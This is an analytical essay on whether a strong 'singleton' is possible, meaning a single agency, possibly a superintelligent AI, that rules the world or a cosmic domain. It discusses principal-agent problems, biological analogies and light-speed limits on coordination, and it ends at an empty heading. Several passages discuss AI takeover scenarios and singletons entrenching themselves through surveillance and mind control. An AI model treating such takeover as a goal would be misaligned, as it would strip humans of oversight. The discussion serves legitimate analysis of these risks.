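# Whether a strong singleton is possible, and what communication and coordination have to do with it

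## What is a singleton, and what would make one strong?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. That agency could be a parliament, a despot, a machine, or something politics has no name for yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, introduced the term in informal remarks in 2002 and wrote them up in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005). He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member.

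On his account, such an agency would have at least two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not use these powers often. A world government that collected taxes, settled borders and could put down any rebellion would qualify even if it left schools, religion and most of the economy alone.

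Whether something is a singleton in its domain depends on whether any rival could interfere with it, and has little to do with its size. Bostrom points out that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach.

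Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is a "transcending upload", a human mind that runs on a computer, grows superintelligent and takes over the world. His earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), adds a stable alliance of leading powers. Some of the examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those cultures together as one agency, and he extends the idea even to a moral code that people enforce on one another.

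At that end of the range, "agency" implies very little. According to Bostrom, the cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all acted together but each party has reason to act alone. A singleton need not be monolithic to do this. It could contain many independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by vote. A superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security, and it might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that served its purposes. Bostrom allows in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a singleton is a monolith only in the trivial sense that it must have some procedure for solving its internal coordination problems.

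The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not". He cites a long historical trend towards larger social units, along with technologies that might help or hinder its formation, and gives no date.

A singleton could end arms races and prevent a scramble for space that would burn up resources everybody might have shared, because it could restrain every party. But a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, and no rival would remain to outcompete it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live.

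### Agents, parts and messages

Bostrom's definition covers the top of the hierarchy, but most arguments against strong singletons are about what happens inside them. These arguments use a few terms from economics and computing.

An agent is a system that uses information to choose actions in pursuit of goals. A chess player who studies the board and moves in order to win is an agent. A sub-agent is a part of a larger agent that is itself an agent. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in Palladium magazine against the idea of a singleton, gives the example of an artificial intelligence whose data centres in the western and eastern United States end up in armed disagreement with each other. Each data centre would be a sub-agent.

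Coordination means fitting the actions of several agents together so that the joint result serves a purpose, as when two people carrying a sofa down a staircase turn at the same moment. It usually takes messages, whose latency and bandwidth are easy to confuse. Latency is the time a message takes to travel between parts of a system. A radio signal from Earth takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a Martian rover around a rock in real time. Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between two parts in a given time. Two surgeons at the same operating table have far more bandwidth between them than two who can only exchange text messages. A channel can have both high bandwidth and high latency, as when a lorry delivers a load of full hard disks.

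The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate (the agent) to serve the interests of the person or body that gave the orders (the principal) when the two have different interests or information. For example, a provincial governor might under-report the harvest to the emperor and keep part of the tax. With perfect information the emperor would catch him, and with identical interests the governor would have no reason to cheat, though he could still make an honest mistake about what the emperor needed.

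### Strong and weak singletons

The phrase "strong singleton" has no settled definition, and writers disagree about whether one is possible partly because they mean different things by it. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues stay close to Bostrom in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. They write that the top agency need not micromanage and could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. The corresponding entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, created by Pablo, requires somewhat more, namely that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. A liberal state can prevent civil war for centuries without being very coherent, so some of Bostrom's own examples become borderline under this definition, depending on how loosely one reads "roughly".

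Palladium's essay attributes an even stronger assumption to the singleton hypothesis, that power and cognition can be fully rationalised in a "stable unified agency", and argues against it. The argument may be right, but Bostrom's definition does not include that assumption, so a world republic full of quarrelling parties could still be a singleton.

A weak singleton can settle conflicts at the top level but may contain people or agents with goals of their own. In a strong singleton, all the parts pursue the same set of goals under one coordinated plan, throughout its domain and indefinitely. The two differ by degree, along three scales.

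Unity is the extent to which the parts share goals and a plan. At the lowest level, they only obey the same few laws. At the highest, each part does what the whole would have it do, given what that part knows. Highly unified parts can still be very specialised, like the members of a surgical team. High unity requires a common plan as well as shared goals. Without one, two copies of one mind with identical values but different information might each send an expedition to the same star and leave the next one empty.

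Reach is the size of the domain, measured here by the time light takes to cross it. A signal at that speed could get from any point on Earth to the opposite side in about a fifteenth of a second. It would take about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, and roughly a hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy.

Duration is harder to define, because an agency can outlast its goals. A world parliament might sit for ten thousand years and reverse its purposes every century, and it would be a singleton throughout. The forum post *what is lock in* reports a 2021 definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that treats permanence of values as a further condition. If an artificial intelligence forms a singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are "locked in". Bostrom likewise keeps permanence out of the definition. He writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if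 surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. For a singleton to be strong, both the agency and its goals must last.

Here is roughly where four examples fall:

| Example | Unity of the parts | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal world state | Low: provinces, parties and citizens keep their own goals under a common constitution | One planet | As long as the constitution holds; policy may change at any election |
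| World dictatorship | Middling: officials follow one plan, often for private reasons | One planet | The ruler's lifetime, or longer if the succession works |
| Near-invisible guardian machine | High inside the machine, low among the inhabitants | One planet or more | Possibly indefinite |
| Single mind spread over many planets | Very high: every part has the same goals and follows the same plan | Light-hours to many light-years | Indefinite, with its goals intact |

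Only the mind spread over many planets is strong on all three scales. Whether the guardian machine is strong depends on whether its inhabitants count as parts. They live in its domain and have goals of their own, so under the definition above it is a weak singleton with a unified core. That combination may well be easier to achieve than strength at every level, because the machine only has to keep itself unified and restrain everyone else.

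A singleton can also have great reach but very little unity. In a note to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how a singleton that colonises space could enforce its laws over cosmic distances for millions of years without disintegrating. He thinks this is "at root a technical problem". The singleton would give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonisers to pass this desire on to any progeny, and another would tighten the checks on progeny as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. If the techniques for doing this did not exist yet, the singleton could postpone colonisation until they did.

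What Bostrom describes there is a weak singleton of enormous size. The colonies need to agree on the basic laws and can differ about everything else, with no common plan. Even this modest arrangement asks for more than a probability of defection that approaches zero, because the risks accumulate. Suppose that the chance of some colony defecting in the *n*th generation is 1/*n*, counting from the second generation, and that the generations are independent. The chance of reaching generation *N* with no defection is then

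(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/*N*) = 1/*N*,

which itself shrinks to nothing, so that sooner or later a defection is certain. If the chance in each generation is 1/*n*² instead, the same kind of product never falls below one half. The checks must therefore improve fast enough for the sum of all future risks to stay finite, and they must do so while the number of colonies grows. A single defection might not be fatal if loyal neighbours could contain it. But a singleton that relied on its neighbours for this would need them to notice in time.

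### Four meanings of "impossible"

Someone who calls a strong singleton impossible could be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The boldest objection to a strong singleton is that the idea is contradictory. On this view, a single agent can't have parts that each choose for themselves, just as a bachelor can't be married, so no technology could produce such an agent. But the objection is only as good as its definitions, and one clear example of an agent with parts that choose for themselves would be enough to answer it.

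A critic might instead hold that the description of a strong singleton makes sense but physics forbids one. The reason might be that no signal travels faster than light, so two parts of a mind a light-year apart would need at least a year to share information. Arguments of this kind depend heavily on how large a region the singleton spans. A limit that rules out close unity across a galaxy may still allow a planet-sized singleton.

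Another claim is that people or machines could build a strong singleton but that it would not last. Anyone who argues this should say how long it would last, since a singleton that held together for a million years would fulfil most of the hopes and fears people have about one. The Palladium essay mainly argues this, although under the heading "No Singleton Is Possible". It claims that any agent that takes over the world will afterwards lose both its coherence and its values. Towards the end, the essay comes closer to arguing that a singleton is a contradiction, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results about the limits of formal systems, but it offers these as suggestive and does not prove that a singleton cannot exist.

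The mildest claim is that a strong singleton could last but is unlikely to arise. Perhaps rivals keep one another from getting far enough ahead, or perhaps the first power able to build one doesn't want to. This is a forecast about history, and it would remain reasonable even if engineers had a sound design. It is also the only one of the four claims that the singleton hypothesis directly addresses, and the hypothesis is about singletons in general, not strong ones in particular. Someone could agree with Bostrom that a singleton is more likely than not, expect it to be a loose federation, and still believe that physics rules out a strong one.

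## Would the parts of a singleton turn against the whole?

People who think that a singleton could form but would not last usually doubt the loyalty of its parts. In 2010, members of LessWrong played a game in which they posted beliefs that the others would probably reject, gave a probability for each, and voted up the ones they disagreed with. One player, mattnewport, gave 90% to the claim that a singleton run by an artificial intelligence is not a stable equilibrium (*All of mattnewport's Comments + Replies*). He therefore thought it very unlikely that one would dominate our future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent today could ever reach. He meant the stability of a state of the universe, not of the machine's mind.

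His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing travels faster than light, so an AI that dominates the physical universe has to act through distant sub-agents, each with sub-goals that serve the whole.
2. Strict control limits how the AI can design these sub-agents and what they can do, so they will probably do their jobs less well than unrestricted ones would.
3. Sub-agents with a lot of autonomy may act against the singleton's higher goals.
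4. A singleton therefore can't get away from the principal-agent problem, and it is not a stable state of the universe.

To support the second premise, he pointed to armies, where units allowed to make their own decisions in the field generally fight better than units that must wait for orders. He also admitted that he saw a singleton as a dystopia and that this might have biased his estimate.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Tightly controlled sub-agents would lose a fight against free ones, but a singleton has no rivals in its domain, so it can tolerate some clumsiness that an army can't. The second premise matters most while the AI is still trying to become a singleton, which is also when mattnewport expected the most conflict with other agents. Afterwards it matters only if the work is too hard for obedient sub-agents, or if the singleton gives in to the temptation to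 build some free ones.

### The replies

A user called wedrifid thought a singleton was the most stable equilibrium conceivable, more stable than a universe without life. Another, orthonormal, wrote that ant colonies generally don't have a principal-agent problem, and that humans have it mostly because evolution made each of us a separate replicator with selfish interests. mattnewport suspected that ants have the problem to some degree. He cited evidence that honeybee workers favour their closest relatives among the larvae when they raise a new queen (biologists have disputed how strong this effect is), and added that ants from different colonies commonly fight. The largest groups we know of with complex coordination are human organisations, and those are full of internal conflict. Orthonormal replied to the point about fighting ants that the comparison was with a single colony.

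Someone else pointed out that animal bodies get cancer and autoimmune disease even though their cells belong together. The reply was that an engineer could do better than evolution here. Software can already copy vital data so reliably that nobody expects ever to see an error. Evolution never went that far, partly because a genome that can't mutate does well only until its environment changes. The point about copying seems right. If a machine checks each copy against a 256-bit fingerprint of the original, a random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of slipping through.

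But perfect copying only determines what a sub-agent is like when it leaves. The next reply pointed out that the sub-agent must then adapt to conditions nobody foresaw, and that two identical probes that land on different worlds will learn different things. The defender of copying took this as conceding that a singleton could stay a singleton if it gave up some adaptability and efficiency. It might willingly accept that loss if the alternative was a race among rival colonisers that used up everything it valued.

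The sceptic thought a singleton would have to restrict its nodes severely to keep them from turning against it. It would have to send them out with all their instructions in read-only memory, which nothing can alter after manufacture. Each node would hold three copies of the instructions and destroy itself if it found a fault in them. It would regularly wipe all its other memory, and a strong directive would forbid it to store anything long-term. Such a node could not adapt at all. The discussion ended with a commenter's reply that failing to imagine a better design is only weak evidence that none exists.

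A node of this kind could still be useful. It could mine an asteroid, report what it saw and leave the learning to a centre that sent out improved models. If the centre were ten light-years away, each correction would take at least twenty years, but that delay is not obviously fatal when nobody is competing. In an intermediate design, a node might keep a permanent record of facts but hold its goals in memory that it could not change. Whether an agent can keep its goals that separate from its knowledge is a harder question, but the exchange did not show that it can't.

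How much harm disloyalty does also matters. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, points out that principal-agent problems typically produce limited and modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to run the kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by hiring cleverer ones. Hanson was writing about people and the machines that serve them, but the same doubt applies to the third premise above. An empire can survive losing a tenth of its taxes to corrupt governors. Sub-agents would have to do more than skim to bring down a singleton, but skimming is enough to stop it from being a *strong* singleton, since a governor who skims has goals of his own.

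Artificial agents can have this problem too. Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue that researchers should treat systems of several artificial agents as principal-agent problems, even when the agents are supposed to share a goal, because the agents hold private information that is hard to observe and their preferences diverge. The paper's claim is about multi-agent systems in general, though, and a designer who knew about the divergence could try to remove it.

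### Factions without an enemy

The 2010 argument depends on distance. The Palladium essay makes the stronger claim that even a singleton that never left Earth would break up.

The essay argues that any large agent has to specialise and to hedge between uncertain strategies, and that both create sub-agencies. Some strategies can only be compared by trying them, so a civilisation unsure whether to rely on industrial machinery or on something more organic has to build both. The two systems then compete for space and resources, and each is toxic to the other. Specialised bodies such as armies, spy agencies and powerful cities develop politics of their own in the same way. They cooperate while they have an outside enemy, but a hegemon is a power with no serious rival, so each faction turns to seeking independence from the others. The factions compete and occasionally go to war, and war strips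 away any values that don't help to win it.

A dictator can't prevent this, according to Palladium, even a superintelligent one. Either the system adapts to evade him, or he takes so much of the conflict into his own head that he loses coherence himself. (The essay adds separate arguments about changing concepts and the limits of self-reference.)

Some history supports the claim about enemies. The Roman historian Sallust thought that fear of Carthage had kept the Republic together, and that the Romans turned on one another after destroying the city in 146 BC. But Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is evidence against the theory. From the late 1630s it went more than two centuries without a major war, internal or external, and had little to fear from abroad. The shoguns kept the regional lords in line by making them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages.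 The regime fell in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived and the factions began to quarrel over the outside threat.

An enemy or hostages can hold factions together, but neither would make a strong singleton, because the lords of Japan still wanted things for their own houses even when they couldn't get them by fighting.

### Parts that want nothing for themselves

According to the essay, even if the sub-agencies "all agree on ultimate values, their practical incentives are irreconcilable." If this is true of every possible agent, giving all the parts of a singleton the same goals would not help prevent conflict between them.

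The parts of human institutions can work against the whole because they share only some of their ultimate values. Two generals may both want their country to be safe, but each also wants promotion and will tell the treasury that his own service needs the money. The same does not follow for parts that share all their ultimate values. Suppose that every part ranks outcomes by one function *U*, which measures how good the whole world is and has no term for the part's own survival, budget or rank. An army with these values would disband itself if its soldiers were more useful elsewhere. Suppose also that the parts follow the joint plan that maximizes the expected value of *U*. A part could gain by departing from the plan only if that raised the expected value of *U*, but then the plan would not have been the best one. So no part has any incentive to defect.

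A small game shows how much depends on the word "only". Two workshops each build half of an engine and choose that half's quality, from 0 to 7. The engine is as good as its worse half. Each workshop cares about the engine's quality, but it also gets a bonus of 4 points for building the worse half, perhaps because that is less work. If they tie, each gets 2 points.

If both choose 7, each scores 9. But a workshop that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10, so it will drop. The other then has a reason to go to 5, and so on down to 0, where both score 2 and the engine is worthless, even though both workshops care about it. The bonus in this example is fairly large, but a much smaller one has the same effect on a finer scale of quality.

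Without the bonus, both can choose 7, and neither has a reason to change. But they can also get stuck at 0, because neither can improve the engine alone. Shared goals make the good outcome stable, but to be sure of reaching it, the workshops need to communicate or have a common plan from the start.

Parts with the same goals can also disagree about facts, and Palladium has a better case here. If one half of a singleton believes that self-replicating machines will destroy everything of value, and the other half believes that the future depends on them, each may try to stop the other, by force if necessary, because both pursue the same *U*. But they could pool their evidence or let a third part decide, and neither has a private reason to refuse. They would have a reason to lie only if they believed that a lie would lead to a better decision, and they would all want a procedure that made lying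 pointless.

The essay's claim is therefore too strong. A critic could still argue that nobody can build parts that want nothing for themselves, or that such parts would not stay that way. Biology provides some evidence on both points.

### How bodies keep their cells in line

A human body has roughly thirty trillion cells, and almost none of them will ever have a descendant outside it. Most of them descend from a single fertilised egg, so they begin with the same genes. A skin cell that dies for the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes into the next generation.

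The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lacks this safeguard. It lives in the soil as separate amoebae, which crawl together when food runs out and form a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the amoebae die to make the stalk. The amoebae that gather may come from different lineages, so a strain that supplies less than its share of the stalk cells can leave more spores. Biologists have found strains in the wild that do this.

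Common descent is not enough by itself, because cells mutate each time they divide. Animals also have mechanisms that stop or kill abnormal cells, which biologists call policing. A protein called p53 responds to damaged DNA by halting cell division or making the cell destroy itself, and about half of human cancers have a mutation in its gene. Immune cells also kill many abnormal cells. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get cancer at about twice the usual rate, although part of the excess comes from viruses that a healthy immune system would have controlled.

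The cells also depend on one another. A liver cell can't get food or oxygen without the rest of the body, so cells that kill the body usually die with it. There are a few exceptions. One venereal tumour began in a single dog and has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years.

Cancer gets past all three barriers. A cell acquires a mutation that lets it divide a little too often, one of its many descendants acquires another that disables p53, and a later one becomes hard for the immune system to recognise. This happens without any planning, through natural selection inside the body, which favours the cells that are growing fastest at the moment even though they will die with their host. The World Health Organization's cancer agency estimates that about one person in five develops cancer, and about one man in nine and one woman in twelve die of it.

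An optimist could infer from these figures that only a minute fraction of a body's trillions of cells ever starts a cancer. But a singleton meant to last indefinitely can't accept a one-in-five chance of serious rebellion every eighty years. The cosmic singleton would also be much larger than a body, and we might expect the danger to grow with the number of parts.

In animals, the risk of cancer mostly doesn't grow with body size. An elephant has perhaps seventy times as many cells as a human. If each were as likely to turn cancerous as a human cell, and one human in five gets cancer, an elephant's chance of avoiding it would be 0.8⁷⁰, or less than one in five million. Biologists call the absence of such an increase Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who noticed in the 1970s that humans do not get vastly more cancer than mice. Vincze and colleagues (2022) examined records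 of about 110,000 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body size. Butler and colleagues (2025) did find more cancer in larger species, but the increase was far smaller than the increase in the number of cells.

Large animals seem to have evolved better ways of policing their cells. Elephants have about twenty copies of the gene for p53, while humans have one. When Abegglen and colleagues (2015) exposed blood cells from both species to radiation, about twice as many of the elephant cells destroyed themselves. Other large animals probably use other methods, and nobody has a complete explanation. Still, elephants are good evidence that an agent with more parts need not suffer proportionally more rebellion.

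But the argument about enemies works better as an argument about selection. Elephants police their cells well because elephants that didn't left fewer calves. Competition between bodies produced the order inside them, but only as much as the competition required. In the United States, nearly nine in ten cancer diagnoses are in people aged fifty or older, when most people have stopped having children and selection no longer has a strong effect. A singleton has no population of rivals from which evolution could select the one with the best policing. It would have to rely on foresight to design its policing, and it might not get a second attempt.

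### Ants without borders

mattnewport mentioned in the 2010 exchange that ant supercolonies exist but have not taken over. The best-known belong to the Argentine ant, which trade has carried from South America to much of the world. Most ants attack members of other nests of their own species. Argentine ants accept any ant that has the right mixture of chemicals on its skin, and in the places they have invaded that can include an enormous number of nests. In 2002, Giraud and colleagues described a supercolony that runs about 6,000 kilometres along the coast from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. Workers from opposite ends of it do not fight, and later tests found that they also tolerate ants from the main supercolonies in California and Japan.

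As a model for a strong singleton, the supercolony covers a large area but has little unity. No information passes from Italy to Spain, no plan covers the whole coast, and the ants in one nest don't know that the other nests exist. Ants from different nests accept each other because they smell alike, which they do because the invaders descend from few founders. This acceptance ends at the edge of the supercolony. A second supercolony lives in Catalonia, and when workers from the two meet, they fight to the death. Researchers estimated that about fifteen million ants died in six months on a border between supercolonies near San Diego.

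The peace may also be temporary in evolutionary terms. A worker in an ordinary nest helps to raise close relatives, while a worker in a supercolony helps ants that are hardly related to her. Selection then does little to keep workers hard-working and sterile. So some biologists suspect that supercolonies are an evolutionary dead end, although nobody has observed one collapse through selfishness. In New Zealand, Argentine ants had vanished from about 40% of the sites researchers revisited, for reasons that remain unclear.

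Orthonormal's single colony is a better comparison, but even a colony relies partly on policing to keep order. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In a hive with a queen, workers lay around 7% of the male eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers eat the eggs. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. With ten fathers, a worker shares on average a quarter of her genes with a son of the queen and only about 15% with a son of another worker. Her own sons carry half her genes, so even with policing, each worker would still do best to raise her own sons and stop the others from doing the same.

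### Copies of one mind

In a singleton made of software, the parts could be more closely related than any bees. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about emulations, computer programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could train one emulation and copy it a million times. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", his term for groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

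His argument is partly economic. An emulation that lets its owner delete it when a job is finished, or return it to an earlier saved state, costs less to run than one that insists on living. Copies that trust one another can also save on contracts, guards and inspections. Resetting a copy erases any changes since the last save, so its loyalty has less time to drift. Reproduction through a single cell has a similar effect in animals, because the offspring doesn't inherit the parent's tumours.

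Shulman argued that selection favors unified groups, because groups with selfish members lose to groups without them. People usually cite selection as a reason a singleton would break up. Shulman thought superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems, but that their capacities and internal unity could also make them dangerous to human values.

But copying a mind does not by itself give the copies a common goal. If an owner copies a man who wants to be rich, there are now two men who each want the same fortune for himself, though they would agree about everything else. They would be natural allies only to the extent that the original cared about things other than himself, or about his copies as much as himself. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this problem because selection, or an owner, picks originals who are willing to be deleted. Such people may be rare, but a single one would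 be enough because he could be copied many times.

His argument also depends on competition between groups, which would end once one superorganism had absorbed or beaten all the others. Any remaining selection would then be among its own members.

### Selection inside a singleton

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, mainly attacks the idea that a superintelligent machine could keep a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, through endless competition and self-improvement. The essay concedes that such a machine might win once and then prevent further competition, but argues that it would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, all of which demand intelligence.

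In the discussion of the essay, a commenter suggested that being a singleton might not be so hard, because the largest fairly coherent powers on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources, and one of them might be stable before it expanded into a rather uniform space. The essayist agreed that a single top-level power could exist, though not an unchanging one, and listed Rome, the Mongols and the British Empire as powers that ruled smaller worlds. None of them escaped selection. The British Empire was intensely inventive at its height, then stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts kept competing. A singleton would either keep growing more intelligent or break up in the same way.

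The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain had to deal with Germany, the United States and a number of independence movements, so it was never close to being a singleton, and its parts had their own goals from the beginning. Stagnation alone also doesn't cause selection among the parts. Selection requires that the parts make new parts, that the new parts inherit differences in behaviour, and that these differences affect how many further parts they make. A singleton can interfere with each of these conditions.

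Suppose that one part in a trillion has an altered goal that makes its lineage grow 1% faster per generation than the loyal ones. If nobody intervenes, altered parts will be the majority after about 2,800 generations. But if the singleton finds and removes 2% of them in each generation, their share shrinks by about 1% a generation. New alterations will keep appearing, but if they affect one new part in a trillion, the altered share settles at around one in ten billion, which a large singleton could presumably tolerate.

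These numbers assume that the inspectors keep catching the same fraction of altered parts, but selection tends to lower that fraction. Altered parts that are harder to detect will leave more descendants, like tumour cells that immune cells no longer recognise. How quickly such parts appear depends mostly on how the singleton makes new parts. Selection has almost no effect if the singleton builds every part from a checked master copy and lets none of them reproduce, because an altered part then has no descendants. The danger mattnewport warned about arises if the singleton lets distant parts redesign themselves and build their own successors because nobody closer to home knows what the local conditions require.

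## At what size does delay turn one agent into several?

Distant parts of a singleton would learn different things even if nobody let them redesign themselves. According to *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, an essay from 2021, this is a reason to expect that very advanced AI will consist of many agents. The argument doesn't need selfish parts or natural selection, only the fact that information takes time to move. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

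1. An AI at or above human level has to keep learning while it is in use, because the world keeps changing.
2. Some of what it has to learn is local. There are things about a place that it can only find out from data gathered there.
3. These data have to travel from where the AI collects them to where it processes them, which takes time and energy.
4. No signal travels faster than light, so the system will become differentiated. It might, for example, develop regional centres that process and compress local data before they pass anything on.
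5. At any given moment, different parts of the system therefore have different information.
6. This difference in information will turn the parts into different individuals, so that the system is in effect several agents.

The author calls this a sketch and warns against reading it as a proof. One objection is that a good enough AI could simulate the rest of the world and would have nothing left to learn. The author replies that modelling the whole world is an NP problem and so takes exponential time. That doesn't follow, because NP problems are those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody has proved that any of them takes exponential time to solve. A better reply is that a simulation has to start from measurements, and small errors in them grow, which is why weather forecasters keep taking readings however good their computers are.

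The first five steps seem right to me only in the sense in which they are right about almost everything.

The staff of a shop in Leeds may know that it has run out of milk before head office does. If a difference in information were enough to make two agents, nothing bigger than a point could be one agent. The argument therefore depends mainly on the sixth step, which needs some account of how large the difference must be, or how long it must last.

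The author expects some readers to accept everything except this step, and to object that a singleton might be spread out as long as it is good at reorganising itself. The author partly agrees that the parts of a distributed system could be coupled tightly enough for "singleton" to be a fair name for it, but suspects that people underestimate how quickly differences in information lead to differences in identity, goals and strategy.

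On this view, being an individual is a matter of degree. The essay suggests that a system acts with a unified purpose when whatever affects one part soon affects the others. A poison that enters the stomach reaches the liver, so even a selfish liver would have reason to help keep poison out. Closely connected parts of an AI would likewise warn each other of danger, while loosely connected parts might share weather forecasts but withhold security information.

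This explains why selfish parts would cooperate less as the connection between them weakened, but not why parts with the same goals would. An ambassador doesn't start to want something different from her government just because she has read different reports, though some ambassadors do adopt their host country's goals. The sixth step therefore requires goals to change along with information, and the essay gives no mechanism for this. It concludes only that, although a single super-system might still exist in some sense, for some purposes it would be more useful to think of it as many agents.

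### How far a decision can reach

Whether delay matters depends on how quickly the parts have to decide something together. Suppose that an agent has a centre, which asks every part for its latest information and waits for the answers before it acts. If the agent is a sphere of radius *R*, the question has to travel a distance *R* to the edge and the answer has to travel the same distance back. This takes at least 2*R*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the decision must take no longer than *t*, then

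*R* ≤ *ct*/2.

A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a simple signal. A mind that decided at that speed could have a radius of 30,000 kilometres, nearly five times the Earth's. A mind a million times faster could have a radius of only 30 metres, about the size of a large office building. A mind that took 200,000 years over each decision could have a radius of 100,000 light years, large enough to contain the Milky Way.

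These are upper limits, because thinking also takes time and many signals travel slower than light in a vacuum. If a part at one edge needs a reply from the opposite edge, the maximum radius halves to *ct*/4. The formula also ignores the expansion of the universe, which prevents a signal sent today from ever reaching galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away.

The table gives some delays for a centre on Earth. The last column is the round trip multiplied by a million, which is how long the wait would seem to a mind a million times faster than ours.

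| Destination | One-way delay | Round trip | Wait for the faster mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite side of the Earth, along the surface | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds | A day and a half |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | A month |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 11 to 84 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

Whether delay splits an agent into several depends on how fast it makes decisions as well as on its size, so there is no particular size at which one agent becomes two. The parts of an agent of any size can decide things together if they do it slowly enough, but above a certain speed they have to act on their own. An Earth-sized machine could be one agent when it plans next year's harvest and many agents when it trades shares in microseconds. The 2021 essay is right that even small delays matter to a fast AI, but a mind that can think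 quickly doesn't have to make every decision quickly.

But a mind that waits so long makes few decisions. At 200,000 years per decision, it would make 50,000 in ten billion years. A person deciding every 0.2 seconds would make that many in under three hours.

The limit applies to the mind that makes the decision, which can be much smaller than the territory it rules. A core on one planet could send orders to machines many light years away. The orders would arrive late, but the core would remain the only decision-maker unless the machines had to choose for themselves. They probably would have to, because some of what they need to know exists only where they are (the second step above).

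### Sandberg's giant computers

Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what physics allows for "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. To measure the effect of delay, he divided the length of a system by the distance a signal covers in one processing step:

*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step).

*S* is roughly the number of steps a part can carry out while it waits for a signal from the far side of the system. Sandberg estimated it at around 1 for a human brain and a hundredth or less for the microchips of the time.

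His imaginary computers have far higher values of *S*. Zeus is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its parts switch in about a trillionth of a second, so *S* is around 4 × 10¹⁰. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A signal between two distant machines takes eleven minutes on average, and *S* is nearly 10¹⁵. Chronos is a ball of extremely dense matter about a hundred kilometres in size. Although it is the smallest of the three, it is the least synchronised, because its parts are so fast that *S* is of the order of 10²⁰.

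Parts of Zeus can stay synchronized at the full speed of its components only within a region about a third of a millimetre across, the size of a grain of sand. But Sandberg calculated that a mind which acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, as ours does, could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delay began to slow it down, and Zeus is well within that limit.

Heat is another reason for large computers to run slowly, as Sandberg showed in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. With one kind of fast circuit and no active cooling, the radius can be at most about 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, the same circuits give off a thousandth of the heat, and the radius can be a thousand times larger, at 470 kilometres. The radius of each region that can stay synchronised grows only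 about thirtyfold. The slower computer therefore does about thirty million times as much work, but it contains about thirty thousand times as many synchronised regions, so it might not suit somebody who wanted a single mind rather than raw computing power.

### Too many links

A large agent would have trouble keeping all its parts informed even if signals were instantaneous, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. An agent with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand parts make 499,500 pairs and ten thousand make nearly 50 million.

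In a solid ball, the number of parts grows with the cube of the radius. Sandberg notes that if every part communicates with every other, the amount of communication grows with the sixth power. Doubling the radius gives eight times as many parts and 64 times as many links. The links are also twice as long on average, so if each one needs its own cable, the builder has to fit 128 times as much cabling into eight times the space.

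Sandberg gave each processor in Zeus only about a hundred links, and only one in a hundred of those is long. Even so, cables fill nearly all of the ball. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick on top of 9,000 kilometres of wiring.

But the parts don't all need direct links to each other. If one of a thousand parts acts as the centre, the other 999 need only one link each, although the centre then has to read everything they send. A hierarchy spreads out the reading. If a thousand workers report to a hundred supervisors, who report to ten managers, who report to one director, there are 1,110 links, and a message between any two workers passes along at most six of them.

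If each worker writes a page, and each supervisor and manager condenses ten pages into one, the director reads ten pages instead of a thousand. The other 99% of the detail never reaches the director. So the number of links limits how much each part can know about the others, and a large agent has to rely on summaries.

### Fast below, slow above

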